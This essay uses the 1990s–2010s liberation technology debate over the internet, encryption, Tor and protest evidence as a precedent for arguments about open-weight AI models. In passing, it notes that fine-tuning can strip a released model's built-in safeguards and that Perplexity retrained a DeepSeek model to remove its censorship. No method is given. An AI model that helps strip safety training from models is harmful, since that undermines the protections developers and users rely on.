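# The liberation technology debate as a precedent for open AI models: the internet, encryption and Tor

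## What is the liberation technology debate, and why is it cited for open AI models?

The liberation technology debate was an argument from the late 1990s through the 2010s about how communications technology would affect dictatorships. Optimists expected the internet, encryption and tools such as the anonymity network Tor to free people living under authoritarian governments. Sceptics expected those governments to master the same technology and become stronger. The name comes from *Liberation Technology*, in which the American political scientist Larry Diamond (2010) applied it to any information and communication technology "that can expand political, social, and economic freedom", which at the time meant computers, the internet, mobile phones and the applications people built on them.

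Much the same argument is now going on about open-weight AI models, whose developers let anyone download the trained model. In November 2026 the *Journal of Democracy*, which had printed Diamond's article in July 2010, published *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* by Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that supports dissidents.

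### Gladstein's case, and Kerley's

Gladstein starts with a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has one night to plan a protest and can only manage it with the help of AI. His first reason for favoring open models is privacy. If she types her plan into ChatGPT or Claude, it goes to a company's server and could reach the authorities. If she runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, the plan stays there. His second reason is access. Closed models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which he says shuts out billions of people, while nobody can stop a person downloading a model from a site such as Hugging Face, a public library of open models. His third reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI can read what users send them, governments can ask for it later, and an employee or a spy can steal it.

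The point about bank cards is the weakest of these. The main chatbots have free versions, and Gladstein's earlier essay for the journal, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (July 2026), puts the number of chatbot users at more than a billion. A card matters more for the paid services that heavy users need. Governments could also block Hugging Face, as they do other websites. The argument rests mostly on privacy, where Gladstein concedes that local AI is still at an early stage and that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists want.

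Those assistants are the reason for the enthusiasm. Gladstein writes in the July essay that until January 2026 the foundation's AI programme mainly investigated how dictators used the technology. Then OpenClaw appeared, a free personal agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to carry out whole tasks for its owner. Activists working with agents have since built online museums for political prisoners and apps for the families of jailed dissidents. But OpenClaw works with the closed models Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as well as with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The museums and apps are evidence that agents help activists, but unless they were built with open models, they don't support the claim that activists need open weights.

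A year before Gladstein's November essay, Beth Kerley's *Autocrats’ Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society* (2025) drew a gloomier conclusion from the same history. Kerley works at the National Endowment for Democracy, the US-funded foundation that held the copyright in the *Journal of Democracy* when Diamond's article appeared, so the debate is partly among a small circle of people. Her paper compares two disappointments. In the early 2010s, studies of China's "networked authoritarianism" dampened the first hopes for the internet. Now the popularity of DeepSeek, whose models censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, undercuts the idea that generative AI would be incompatible with strict government control of speech.

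Networked authoritarianism is Rebecca MacKinnon's term for a regime that allows lively online discussion while keeping control through censorship, surveillance and punishment. *Networked Authoritarianism in China and Beyond* (MacKinnon, 2010) gives an example that complements Kerley's. A documentary crew showed Beijing university students the 1989 photograph of a man standing in front of a tank, and most did not recognise it, though all of them had fast internet access.

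Gladstein and Kerley can both be right, because Gladstein is concerned with who sees a user's question and Kerley with the answer the model gives. A model on a dissident's laptop could keep her question private and still give her the Communist Party's account of 1989. Kerley doesn't call for restricting open models; she recommends supporting the civic groups that build tools against censorship. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union even counts DeepSeek as a point in favor of openness. In *Open vs. Closed*, Stanley (2025) notes that the search company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove the censorship, which no outsider could have attempted with a closed model.

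Sources disagree about how much danger open models are in. Gladstein writes that the leading American AI companies and government officials oppose them. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the few people whose proposals are incompatible with open weights see losing them as collateral damage and take no pleasure in it. Policymakers in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

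### The technology in plain terms

Internet filtering blocks access to websites from within the network. Diamond explains that in China, a handful of state-run operators monopolise the connection to the rest of the world. Their equipment can check each request against a list of forbidden sites and discard any that match, and the user sees an error saying the site can't be found. A circumvention tool hides the real destination from the filter. With a virtual private network (VPN), the user's device connects to a computer abroad that is not on the list, and that computer fetches the page. Tor sends encrypted traffic through several volunteer computers in turn, so that no single one can identify both the user and the site.

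Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Public-key encryption gives each person two keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the secret key opens it, so two strangers can write to each other safely without first meeting to agree on a code. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company carrying the message cannot hand over a readable copy.

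An AI language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which, in Stanley's description, represent how strongly words go together. To answer a prompt, a computer converts it into numbers and does arithmetic on them with the weights. Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough machine can do this. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own or a partner's servers, so users have to send every prompt there, where it is readable in ordinary use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and a user who runs it on their own device has a local model.

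Many people use open-weight models on someone else's server, and the server's owner can ordinarily read their prompts, just as OpenAI or Anthropic could. "Open-weight" is also a weaker description than "open source", because a user can run and alter an open-weight model without knowing what data it was trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

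### From the crypto wars to open weights

- 1970s. Academic researchers invent public-key encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA), fearing for its ability to read foreign communications, tries to stop the funding of such work and then to bring it under arms-export rules. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, tells the story.
- 1990s. The crypto wars are at their sharpest. The US government restricts exports of strong encryption as a munition, and in 1993 it proposes the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a spare key for the authorities. In 1996 a National Research Council report concludes that wider use of encryption does more good than harm. Most of the export controls go within a few years.
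- 2002. Developers release the first public version of Tor, which grew out of research at the US Naval Research Laboratory.
- June 2009. Iranians protest against the declared result of a presidential election, and foreign commentators talk of a "Twitter revolution".
- 2010. In a speech on 21 January, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton makes open internet access a theme of American diplomacy. The internet freedom agenda that follows includes grants for circumvention and security tools. Diamond's article appears in July and MacKinnon's paper in October.
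- 2011. In the Arab Spring, protesters who organise partly through Facebook and mobile phones bring down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. That April, in the *Journal of Democracy*, MacKinnon (2011), in *Liberation Technology*, warns against assuming that internet access is enough to democratise a repressive regime.
- June 2013. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gives journalists documents on mass surveillance, including the agency's access to data held by American internet companies. Over the next few years the big messaging services extend end-to-end encryption.
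- 2023 to 2025. Meta gives selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, and the file leaks. DeepSeek publishes its R1 model in early 2025 under a permissive licence. In August 2025 OpenAI releases its first open-weight models in more than five years.
- 2026. More than 150 companies sign a letter in support of open weights, and Gladstein's essay follows in November.

### Three precedents

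That list holds three different kinds of thing, and people who cite "the lesson of the internet" for open models often run them together.

The internet was a mass medium, so the evidence about it concerns what happened to whole societies once many people were online. That depended heavily on what governments and movements did next. Diamond held in 2010 that political organisation and strategy, along with deeper social and economic forces, would decide who won. Anyone who cites the internet in favour of open models is therefore making a prediction about society, and has to account for China's record as well as Tunisia's. In practice, the people who cite it are often making claims about competition and national influence. Mozilla's chief technology officer recalls how an open community stopped one company from controlling how people reached the web. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency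 lobby group Coin Center, credits American success in the internet era to open systems. The 2026 industry letter, which Microsoft (2026) has published, cites open-source software and what it did for American engineers and entrepreneurs. These claims could all be true even if students in Beijing still did not recognise the photograph. The Center for Data Innovation stays closer to the older debate by asking states to commit to principles for generative AI like those behind the free and open internet.

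Once the mathematics of encryption was in print, any competent programmer could turn it into software that worked without anyone's permission or continued help. Vermeer, writing for the research institute RAND, reports that the US government tried and failed to stop the spread of open-source encryption. Export controls very likely did slow the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway, American software firms lost sales, and the deliberately weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes that lasted for decades. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that relies heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. Coin Center argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to use the Clipper Chip, so the weakened product would have hampered only the people defending themselves.

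None of this settles whether the spread of a tool is good. The case for caution also rests on the fact that nobody can take back a published file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards by training it further. If governments cannot stop a model from spreading after publication, the decision to publish matters more.

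Tor needs people to keep it running. Volunteers run the relays, and funders pay developers to counter new methods of blocking. If they all stopped, the code would survive, but a user in Tehran would have nothing to connect to. A downloaded model doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps working on a laptop with no connection. The supply of good open models may be vulnerable in the same way as Tor, though this is an inference that nobody has shown to be true. Mozilla puts open models about four months behind closed ones. They keep up only because companies continue to pay for training new models and choose to publish them, and an activist who wants more than last year's model depends on both.

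### What an argument from precedent has to show

The older debate also relied on precedents. Diamond reminded enthusiasts that people had once hailed the telegraph as a tool of peace and understanding, and that the bloodiest century in history followed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the simple form of such arguments. The old case resembles the new one in certain known respects and had some further feature, so the new one has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion is never certain, and adding more resemblances may not help. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and concluded that they might well be inhabited. The resemblances were real, but Reid had not shown that they made the Earth habitable.

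The philosopher Mary Hesse called the likenesses between two cases "horizontal" relations and the connections within one case, such as cause and effect, "vertical" relations. To apply a result from encryption or the internet to AI, someone has to identify what produced that result and then find the same thing in open models.

End-to-end encryption defeats a government's demand to a messaging company because the company does not hold the key. On this one point, the precedent carries over to a model run locally, because no company holds the prompt. It does not carry over to an equally open model run on a rented server.

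A bolder argument is that open models will withstand dictators as encryption withstood the NSA. Encryption did so because encrypting a message takes very little computation, while breaking a well-made cipher without the key takes more than any state can muster. Language models do not seem to give dissidents a similar advantage, since an interior ministry can download the same file and run it on far more machines.

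The earlier technologies also differ from AI in their risks. Vermeer observes that the internet began with no overt risks to human safety or national security, and that the dangers of spreading encryption were probably smaller than those now under discussion for AI. Supporters of open release reasonably answer that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools, rather than the dangers of AI in general. The US telecommunications agency NTIA adopted that standard in its 2024 report on open models and counted closed models among the other tools.

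## What did optimists and sceptics expect the internet to do to dictatorships?

Hardly any serious writer in this debate held that internet access alone would bring down a dictator. Journalists and politicians came closest. In 2005 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote that China's leaders were "digging the Communist Party's grave" by giving people broadband, which MacKinnon later quoted as an example of breathless optimism. Optimistic scholars made narrower arguments about specific things citizens could now do and specific burdens rulers would now face.

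### What the optimists argued

Diamond assumed that authoritarian rule depends on controlling information. Radio and television suit such control because a few stations broadcast to everyone else. The internet and mobile phones let the audience broadcast too, and reach thousands of people instantly. He expected this to widen the public sphere (the space in which citizens discuss common affairs) and to make officials easier to monitor and protests faster to organise. He thought citizens who used these tools well enough could bring down authoritarian governments, and that in several countries they already had.

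Diamond's main example of a wider public sphere is Malaysia, where the government and the ruling coalition dominated newspapers and broadcasting but left the internet fairly free. In November 1999 two journalists, Steven Gan and Premesh Chandran, spent about $9,000 of their own money to start an online newspaper, Malaysiakini. It quickly became known for revealing that an establishment paper had cropped the jailed opposition leader, Anwar Ibrahim, out of a group photograph. By July 2008 it was the country's most visited news site, with about 2.5 million visitors a month. In March 2008 the ruling coalition had its worst election in half a century and lost its two-thirds majority. Diamond gives online news some of the credit, but he admits that its effect is hard to separate from the effects of a more effective opposition and a younger, better-educated population.

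The Chinese example is more dramatic. In March 2003 police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who could not produce his residence permit, and three days later he died in custody after a beating. A liberal newspaper, *Southern Metropolis Daily*, investigated and published the story. Websites across China copied it, people posted their own experiences of detention, and an online petition asked the national legislature to review the rules. In June the government announced that it would close all its detention centres for migrants, more than 800 of them. Local officials then jailed the newspaper's editor, Cheng Yizhong, and three of his colleagues. Cheng was released without charge but lost his job.

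Diamond's optimists and pessimists can both cite this case as evidence. Newspaper reporters did the investigating, and the internet turned their report into a national scandal. The state backed down on the regulation but punished the people who had embarrassed it.

Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, gave a reason why the tools should help crowds in particular. Governments and companies can act together because someone gives orders. Shirky (2011) argued in *The Political Power of Social Media* that a loose group can make up for the lack of orders with "shared awareness", meaning that each member understands the situation and knows that everyone else does too. In January 2001 Filipinos forwarded a text message, "Go 2 EDSA. Wear blk", which told them which Manila avenue to go to and what colour to wear. Over a million people turned up within days, and President Joseph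 Estrada fell.

Shirky's best illustration is the earthquake in Sichuan, China, in May 2008. People already knew that builders and local officials were corrupt. When badly built schools collapsed on their pupils, parents, many of them mothers who had lost an only child, posted evidence of the damage and of their protests online. The government at first allowed reporting, then in June began arresting protesters and threatening journalists. In Shirky's view, the government could tolerate citizens knowing about the corruption but feared what would happen once they all knew that the others knew.

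Shirky's earlier essay *The Net Advantage* adds a mechanism from the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, the information cascade. A few bold people protest. If the government hardly reacts, the people watching learn that protest is safer or more worthwhile than they had thought, and some of them join the next one. A still more cautious group then learns from that protest. A government that cracks down early can stop the process with little harm to itself, while one that waits may lose, or may win but ruin its legitimacy. Shirky expected phones and social media to give protesters a "net advantage" in these contests, because they make it easier to assemble and to film the police.

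### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler who sees a cascade coming could switch off the network, but that would harm a modern economy, which needs working phones, and affect people who had no quarrel with the government. If the ruler leaves the network on, the government's critics can keep using it. This is called the dictator's dilemma, though Shirky prefers "conservative dilemma" because elected governments, churches and companies face it too. He gives the example of Bahrain, which banned Google Earth after someone circulated a map marking public land that the royal family had taken. Far more Bahrainis learned of the map through the ban than had known of it before, and the government lifted the ban after four days.

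Ethan Zuckerman of Harvard's Berkman Center argued that activists should prefer popular tools to ones made for dissidents, an idea he called the "cute cat theory of digital activism". As Shirky reports it, a government can shut down a tool made for dissidents with little political backlash. But if it blocks a site where millions share pictures of cats, it angers people who had never thought about politics and may give them a reason to think about it.

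Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer who was the debate's best-known sceptic and a harsh critic of Zuckerman, made a very similar point. In *Whither Internet Control?*, Morozov (2011) discussed Haystack, an anti-censorship program that American activists designed for Iranian dissidents. He observed that Iran had a strong incentive to watch Haystack's users, since anyone running it was presumably a dissident. By contrast, plenty of people used Tor to look at pornography, which gave its other users some cover.

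A government can partly escape the dilemma by cutting off one region for a limited time, as Morozov pointed out to Shirky. China did this in Xinjiang after the ethnic riots of July 2009. MacKinnon reports that the whole province had no internet for six months and that business people had to travel to neighbouring Gansu to communicate with their customers. The shutdown did serious harm, but most of it fell on Xinjiang. A government can also make sure people have somewhere else to post cat pictures. Morozov expected states to promote domestic rivals to Google, Facebook and Twitter, which would be stricter about what users could say.

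Morozov also foresaw censorship tailored to the individual, as advertising already was. A banker who read only financial news and whose online friends were all bankers could browse whatever she liked, while a man with five activist friends would see only government sites. Morozov wrote that combining artificial intelligence with analysis of people's social networks would limit the economic damage of censorship, and so remove one of governments' main reasons not to censor more.

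The political scientist Henry Farrell (2011), reviewing Morozov's book *The Net Delusion* for *Times Higher Education*, called predictive censorship of this kind a fantasy, because the technology behind targeted advertising was too crude to pick out a likely dissident. He may well have been right that demographic data is a poor guide to someone's politics, but his objection has less force against a language model that can analyse what people write. This is an inference from what such models can do, and it doesn't show that any government has escaped the dilemma.

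Zuckerman's theory seems to apply to open-weight models, though this too is an inference. Programmers, companies and students download the same models as dissidents, so a government that banned them would hurt its own economy. But a domestic substitute would again reduce that harm. A country loses much less by blocking foreign models if it has capable ones of its own, trained to avoid forbidden subjects, and China already has DeepSeek.

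### Morozov's two kinds of control

*The Net Delusion* accused Western policymakers of two mistakes, cyber-utopianism and internet-centrism. Cyber-utopianism is a naive belief that online communication emancipates people, and a refusal to admit its downside. Internet-centrism, as Milton Mueller summarised it in a review for the Internet Governance Project, exaggerates how far the internet can transform a society. It assumes that a "logic of the internet" reshapes every place the internet reaches, and ignores how local conditions change the internet.

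Morozov argues in his article that the success of liberation technology might leave dissidents worse off. Governments control speech by technological means, such as a filter that blocks sites containing certain words, and by sociopolitical means, such as a law that makes blogging platforms screen their users' posts. Circumvention tools work only against the technological kind. A government whose filters fail may therefore rely more on laws, intimidation and prison, finding it "harder to censor blogs, but still rather easy to jail bloggers". Dissidents would then face obstacles that software cannot remove.

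Morozov presented this as a possibility, and said that scholars knew little about how the two kinds of control affect each other. The jailing of Cheng Yizhong shows that the danger is real. But prison is an imperfect substitute for a filter, because it deters people who write and organise but does much less to stop the millions who only want to read. This is presumably why governments that can jail their critics still pay for filters. Shirky replied that governments also face consequences for using violence. He wanted the United States to increase those consequences by demanding the release of people imprisoned for what they did online.

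Mueller thought Morozov's book was excellent on American foreign policy and confused about almost everything else. Morozov mostly uses "internet freedom" to mean a US government programme to promote democracy abroad, but sometimes he uses it to mean the principle that states should largely leave people's use of the internet alone. Someone can hold that principle without expecting the internet to topple dictators, so showing that the programme is naive doesn't refute the principle. Mueller also pointed out that Morozov was internet-centric himself when he blamed the internet for gang wars and the trade in endangered species because the people involved went online.

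I would expect the same confusion in arguments about open models.

Someone can support publishing model weights for the sake of privacy or free inquiry without predicting that doing so will weaken any government. Evidence against that prediction would not affect their argument.

Farrell complained that Morozov's standards of proof were inconsistent. Morozov stresses how little anyone knows when he attacks Washington, but he writes as if the evidence were much stronger than it is when he suggests that the internet may suit dictators better than democrats.

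### Gladwell on friends and strangers

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell doubted that social media helped protesters much. In *Small Change*, Gladwell (2010) argued that dangerous protest depends on close friendships and on a hierarchy that can plan and enforce discipline. Social media connect acquaintances and strangers in networks without leaders, so he expected them to produce a lot of participation, but mostly in activities that require little sacrifice.

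Gladwell's best evidence comes from the sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. Three volunteers were kidnapped and killed within days of arriving, and about a quarter of those in the programme dropped out. McAdam found that the dropouts had been as committed to the cause as those who stayed, but that those who stayed were far more likely to have close friends who were also going. Gladwell contrasts this with the Facebook page of the Save Darfur Coalition, whose 1,282,339 members had given an average of nine cents each.

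Shirky accepted that barely committed people cannot make the world better by clicking, but replied that this does not show what committed people can do with the same tools. According to the journalist Mathew Ingram, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci objected that weak ties can connect to strong ones. Farrell wrote in a comment under Crooked Timber's *Blogs, Bullets and Bullshit* (2010) that the claims about weak and strong ties might be right or wrong, and that the data were too limited to tell.

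One of Gladwell's own examples supports Shirky's argument about shared awareness. The East German opposition of 1989 consisted of several hundred groups of about a dozen people each, with few telephones and little contact between groups. But they all knew that people gathered on Monday nights outside St Nicholas Church in Leipzig. Friendship explains who was willing to go, but hundreds of separate groups became one crowd because they shared an awareness of the time and place, which they achieved without the internet.

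Gladwell and Shirky argued again in *Foreign Affairs* in 2011, after the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. Gladwell, quoted in MediaPost's *Gladwell on Social Media and Revolution So Wrong*, asked what evidence there was that earlier revolutions had suffered from a lack of communication tools. *From Innovation to Revolution* (2011) summarises Shirky's answer, which was that social media let insurgents adopt new strategies and coordinate faster and on a larger scale. Gladwell's question is fair, but famous revolutions are the wrong place to look for an answer, because their organisers did find a way to communicate. Uprisings that never started because nobody could spread the word left few records.

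### Why a noisy internet might keep a government in power

Sceptics had been collecting evidence from particular countries well before Morozov's book. In *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003), Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas examined eight authoritarian or semi-authoritarian countries, among them China, Cuba, Singapore and Egypt. They studied how officials and businesses, as well as dissidents, used the internet in each country. Many of these uses posed no threat to the government, and some strengthened it, for example by improving public services.

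MacKinnon goes further and argues that under networked authoritarianism even successful criticism can help the rulers. She draws on the political scientist Yongnian Zheng, who distinguishes campaigns of "voice", which ask the government to put something right, from campaigns of "exit", which ask for an end to one-party rule or for a region's independence. Voice campaigns often succeed in China because a reforming official can use public anger against hard-line colleagues, whereas all officials share an interest in crushing exit campaigns. The government also learns from voice campaigns what is going wrong while there is still time to fix it. Online activism can therefore grow, and often succeed, without making the ruling party less secure.

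Diamond's Chinese cases fit this pattern. The campaign after Sun Zhigang's death sought the repeal of one set of regulations and succeeded. Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy and the rule of law, appeared online in December 2008 with just over 300 signatures and gained more than 5,000 within a month. Officials suppressed all mention of it and shut down countless supporting blogs. The two campaigns had much the same tools and differed mainly in what they asked for. Two cases can't establish a rule, but Zheng's distinction explains why one campaign succeeded and the other failed.

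Shirky had noticed the same thing but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that middle-class Chinese demanding less corrupt local government were a greater danger to the Party than Tibetans or Uighurs demanding autonomy. In his view, ordinary grievances build a public sphere over years or decades, which then leads to democracy. Zheng and MacKinnon thought that the Party prolongs its rule by dealing with these grievances. Both views predict that petitions will sometimes succeed, so a successful petition doesn't show which is right.

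### Disagreements of fact and of emphasis

Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics was about emphasis. In *The Net Advantage*, Shirky conceded that he had been too optimistic because he had described how citizens coordinate and neglected how governments respond. In *Texting Toward Utopia*, a *Boston Review* essay, Morozov granted that technology was increasingly important to dissent and complained mainly that nobody could separate cause from effect. Both thought the State Department, whose policy Hillary Clinton had set out in January 2010, expected too much from tools. In *Liberation vs. Control*, Deibert and Rohozinski (2010) called the choice between liberation and control misleading.

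Diamond ended his article by saying that people, organisations and governments, not technology, would determine the outcome, and MacKinnon quoted the line with approval. The line is true, but it doesn't show that technology matters little. A guest post on the blog Crooked Timber (2011) compares this way of talking to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. People do the killing, but they kill far more when they have handguns. Similarly, a phone might greatly increase the amount of protest without being the reason for it.

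Morozov and Shirky disagreed about what had happened in some events. The table sets out their positions, mostly from their 2010 debate, *Digital Power and Its Discontents*.

| Event | Shirky | Morozov |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2009 | Phones and social media helped to turn scattered discontent into a protest movement | The online campaign was lively, but there was little sign that it coordinated people in the streets |
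| Belarus, 2006 | Protesters organised with social tools, and a swift, harsh response defeated them | About as many people would have come without the internet, and the government was fairly popular |
| China after the Sichuan earthquake | The protests by bereaved mothers terrified the government, with good reason | Officials were learning to defuse anger without formal censorship |
| Eastern Europe, 1989 | Photocopied literature strengthened the groups that took power when the state was weak | Communist governments may simply have run out of money, whatever the opposition was copying |

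Morozov's evidence on China was a case from Yunnan province, where a young man had died in police custody. Officials left angry online comments up, invited internet users to apply to investigate, and sent fifteen of them to the prison. They found nothing conclusive. The public learned only later that nearly all fifteen were current or former employees of the state media.

The two also read censorship differently. Shirky took the blocking of Facebook and text messages as a sign that rulers feared coordination among citizens, and were right to. Morozov answered that Iran blocked Facebook because it could, and because doing so showed that it was still in charge. Cambodia had turned off text messaging around its 2007 elections, and he doubted that it did so because it expected a revolt organised by text message. Morozov's argument is stronger, because governments do not always block sites out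 of fear, and when they do, their fear is at most evidence of what they believe.

Shirky's view of Twitter holds up better. Geoff Shullenberger, in *The New Net Delusion* (2020), recalls that Morozov cited an analysis that found as few as sixty active Twitter accounts in Tehran during the 2009 protests. That is strong evidence against a Twitter revolution, but Shirky had already written that mobile phones were the protesters' most important tools and that Twitter mostly brought them attention from the West.

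### Four claims that evidence could test

The most basic claim is that the tools increase protest. Shirky thought they did, while Gladwell thought they increased only protest that takes little effort or risk. Counting protesters who own phones cannot show whether the tools increase protest, because people with a grievance may be more likely both to go online and to march. Researchers would have to compare similar places that gained internet access at different times, or find some other way to separate the effect of access from the effect of discontent.

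Protests could become more common but less successful, because a tool that gathers a crowd quickly might gather one without the leadership and discipline that Gladwell considered essential. Shirky summarized the early statistical work as showing that such tools probably did no harm to democracy in the short run and might help in the long run, with the largest effects where public debate already restrained the government.

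Sceptics also claimed that states adapt. By 2011 nobody disputed that governments were censoring the internet, monitoring it and flooding it with propaganda, so more examples would prove little. The open question was whether governments could do this well and cheaply enough to cancel what citizens had gained. Morozov added, in his reply to Shirky in Prospect, that protests are rare in authoritarian states and that what happens between elections is often more important. A fair test would therefore also have to cover the years without protests or elections.

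The last claim is that people use the access they are given. Farrell thought public indifference might be a bigger problem for online activists than censorship, since most people under dictatorships, as elsewhere, prefer entertainment to human rights reports. Shirky had already answered the complaint that most people use new media for shopping, socialising or distraction. He wrote that far more people in the 1500s read erotic novels than read Martin Luther's "Ninety-five Theses", yet the theses had an enormous political effect. But he also told Morozov that not much would change if China removed its filters on foreign sites while keeping the same control over how its citizens communicated with one another. Of the four claims, this last one is the easiest to test on individuals, because a researcher can give some people an uncensored connection and see what they read.

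## Did phones and social media help people protest, and did the protests succeed?

By 2020 economists had good evidence, from Africa between 1998 and 2012 and from Russia in 2011, that phones and social networks could increase protest. They compared places within the same country that the technology had reached at different times for reasons unrelated to politics. The record on whether the protests won anything lasting is much less encouraging.

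### Lightning and phone masts in Africa

Manacorda and Tesei (2020) borrowed Diamond's phrase for the title of *Liberation Technology: Mobile Phones and Political Mobilization in Africa*. They divided the continent into 10,409 squares, each about 55 kilometres across. For each square and year from 1998 to 2012, they calculated the share of the population that a mobile signal reached and counted the protests. The coverage data came from the phone industry's maps, and the protest counts came from three databases of news reports, one compiled by software and two by hand. The share of Africans within reach of a signal rose from about 9 to 64 percent over the period. Nearly all of this coverage was 2G, which carries calls, text messages and very basic internet, so the study provides little evidence about social media.

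Phone companies tend to build in towns first, and towns have more protests anyway, so Manacorda and Tesei needed something that delayed phones in some places but had no other connection with protest, which economists call an instrument. They chose lightning, and the method works like this:

1. Lightning damages phone masts. Protecting the masts costs money, and customers are less keen on a phone that keeps cutting out, so coverage spreads more slowly where storms are frequent.
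2. NASA satellites record how much lightning each square gets. In a square with one standard deviation more lightning than average, coverage grew about a quarter of a percentage point less each year, which adds up to nearly four points over the whole period.
3. The researchers use lightning to predict each square's coverage, and work with the prediction instead of the actual figure. This removes differences that arose because, say, a company chose to serve a restless city first.
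4. They compare squares in the same country and year, and see whether the difference in protest between covered and uncovered squares depends on how the national economy is doing.

In simplified form, the equation is:

protests = β₁ × coverage + β₂ × (coverage × economic growth) + fixed differences between squares + differences between countries and years

The second coefficient, β₂, measures how the effect of coverage changes with growth. It is about −5.8 with the software-compiled database, so if growth falls by four percentage points (0.04), the gap in protests per person between a fully covered square and one with no signal widens by about 23 percent. The hand-compiled databases give 8.6 and 7.5 percent, which is why the result is usually summarized as 8 to 23 percent.

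On average, though, phone coverage had no detectable effect on protest. African economies mostly grew quickly in these years, and coverage made no difference in good times. This supports the claim that phones amplify grievances people already have, but not the simpler, more optimistic claim that they bring protest wherever they go. In 2008, food prices rose about 12 percent in both Senegal and Mali. Senegal, where a signal reached 74 percent of the population, had food riots in 2007 and 2008, while Mali, where it reached 7 percent, had none.

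The method assumes that lightning affects protest only through phones, which may not hold because stormy regions also differ in climate and farming. Manacorda and Tesei control for many of these differences and make two checks that I find persuasive. In the 1990s, before phones spread, lightning had no relation to how protests responded to the economy. The pattern also still appears when they count only protests in months with almost no lightning.

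I trust the direction of the effect more than the 23 percent estimate of its size. Letting the effect of a downturn also vary with rainfall, temperature, population and night-time light didn't change the estimate's sign, but the estimate was then statistically significant in only one of the three databases. Leaving out 2011 and 2012, the years of the Arab Spring, made the estimate insignificant in one database.

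To find out why phones mattered, the researchers matched about 78,000 respondents in the Afrobarometer, a survey of public attitudes, to their squares. When the economy deteriorated, phone users became more likely than other people to think that the country was doing much worse and to distrust the president, although they were no more likely to be out of work. This suggests that phones spread information. There is weaker evidence that phone users also responded more to other people's protests. If ten more people in every hundred nearby protested, someone without a phone became about 6.5 percentage points more likely to join in, and the increase was about 3.6 points larger for someone with a phone. A difference at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five if phones had no effect.

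Manacorda and Tesei use these estimates to attribute about half of the effect to information and half to coordination. They call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope". It is less reliable than the main result because the survey covers too few places and years for the lightning method to work, so unmeasured differences between people who own phones and those who don't may bias it.

The effect was stronger in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media, as optimists would have predicted. In a summary of their research, Manacorda and Tesei argue that governments let phones spread anyway because they weigh the political risk against the economic gains, which is the dictator's dilemma again. They also warn that their results come mostly from poor countries with weak states and may not apply to autocracies that are good with technology.

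### A student network in Russia

The best evidence on social media comes from VKontakte (VK), Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Pavel Durov launched it in October 2006, shortly after studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to join through an online forum. The students' friends and relatives back home joined early, and their home towns stayed ahead in VK use for years because people join the network their friends are on.

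In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova used this accident to estimate VK's effect on protest. A city that sends many students to Saint Petersburg may be unusual in other ways, so they compared the number it sent in Durov's years with the numbers it sent slightly earlier and later. Only the students from Durov's years should have given VK a head start in their home city. The study measured protest in 625 cities on the weekend of 10 and 11 December 2011, after a fraudulent parliamentary election. A city with 10 percent more VK users was 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest, and had 19 percent more protesters.

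VK seems to have helped people who were already angry find one another. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest. VK's effect on protests was larger in big cities, where organising is harder. Protests were also smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the election fraud on both. Surprisingly, VK did not turn people against the government. In cities where more people used it, the ruling party did slightly better, and a survey a few weeks before the election found people there less willing to protest. These findings fit Shirky's argument about shared awareness much better than the idea that censored facts bring people onto the streets.

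The 2023 *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* corrected the coordinates of 58 cities. The wrong coordinates had led to errors in the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg that the study controlled for. With the right coordinates, the two distances were almost perfectly correlated, and the instrument was no longer usable. A standard measure of its strength, which researchers often want to be at least 10, fell from about 11 to 0.7.

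The researchers blame the overlap between the two distances. If they use only one of them, or replace both with driving distances, they get the original results again. Choosing controls after seeing which ones restore a result gives readers reason to doubt it, although driving distance is a sensible measure of how hard it was for a Russian student to reach the university. It is more reassuring that, even in the version that failed, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years had more protests.

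I am still cautious about the 4.6 points. An ordinary comparison of cities, with the same controls but no instrument, implies an increase of about 0.7 points, and about 4 percent more protesters instead of 19. The instrument may correct a bias in the ordinary comparison, or it may inflate the estimates.

Another limit, which no correction could remove, is that the protests took the Russian government by surprise. *Social media and protest participation* (2023), a later summary by the researchers, says that a government that anticipates the danger could censor posts about collective action or manipulate what people read.

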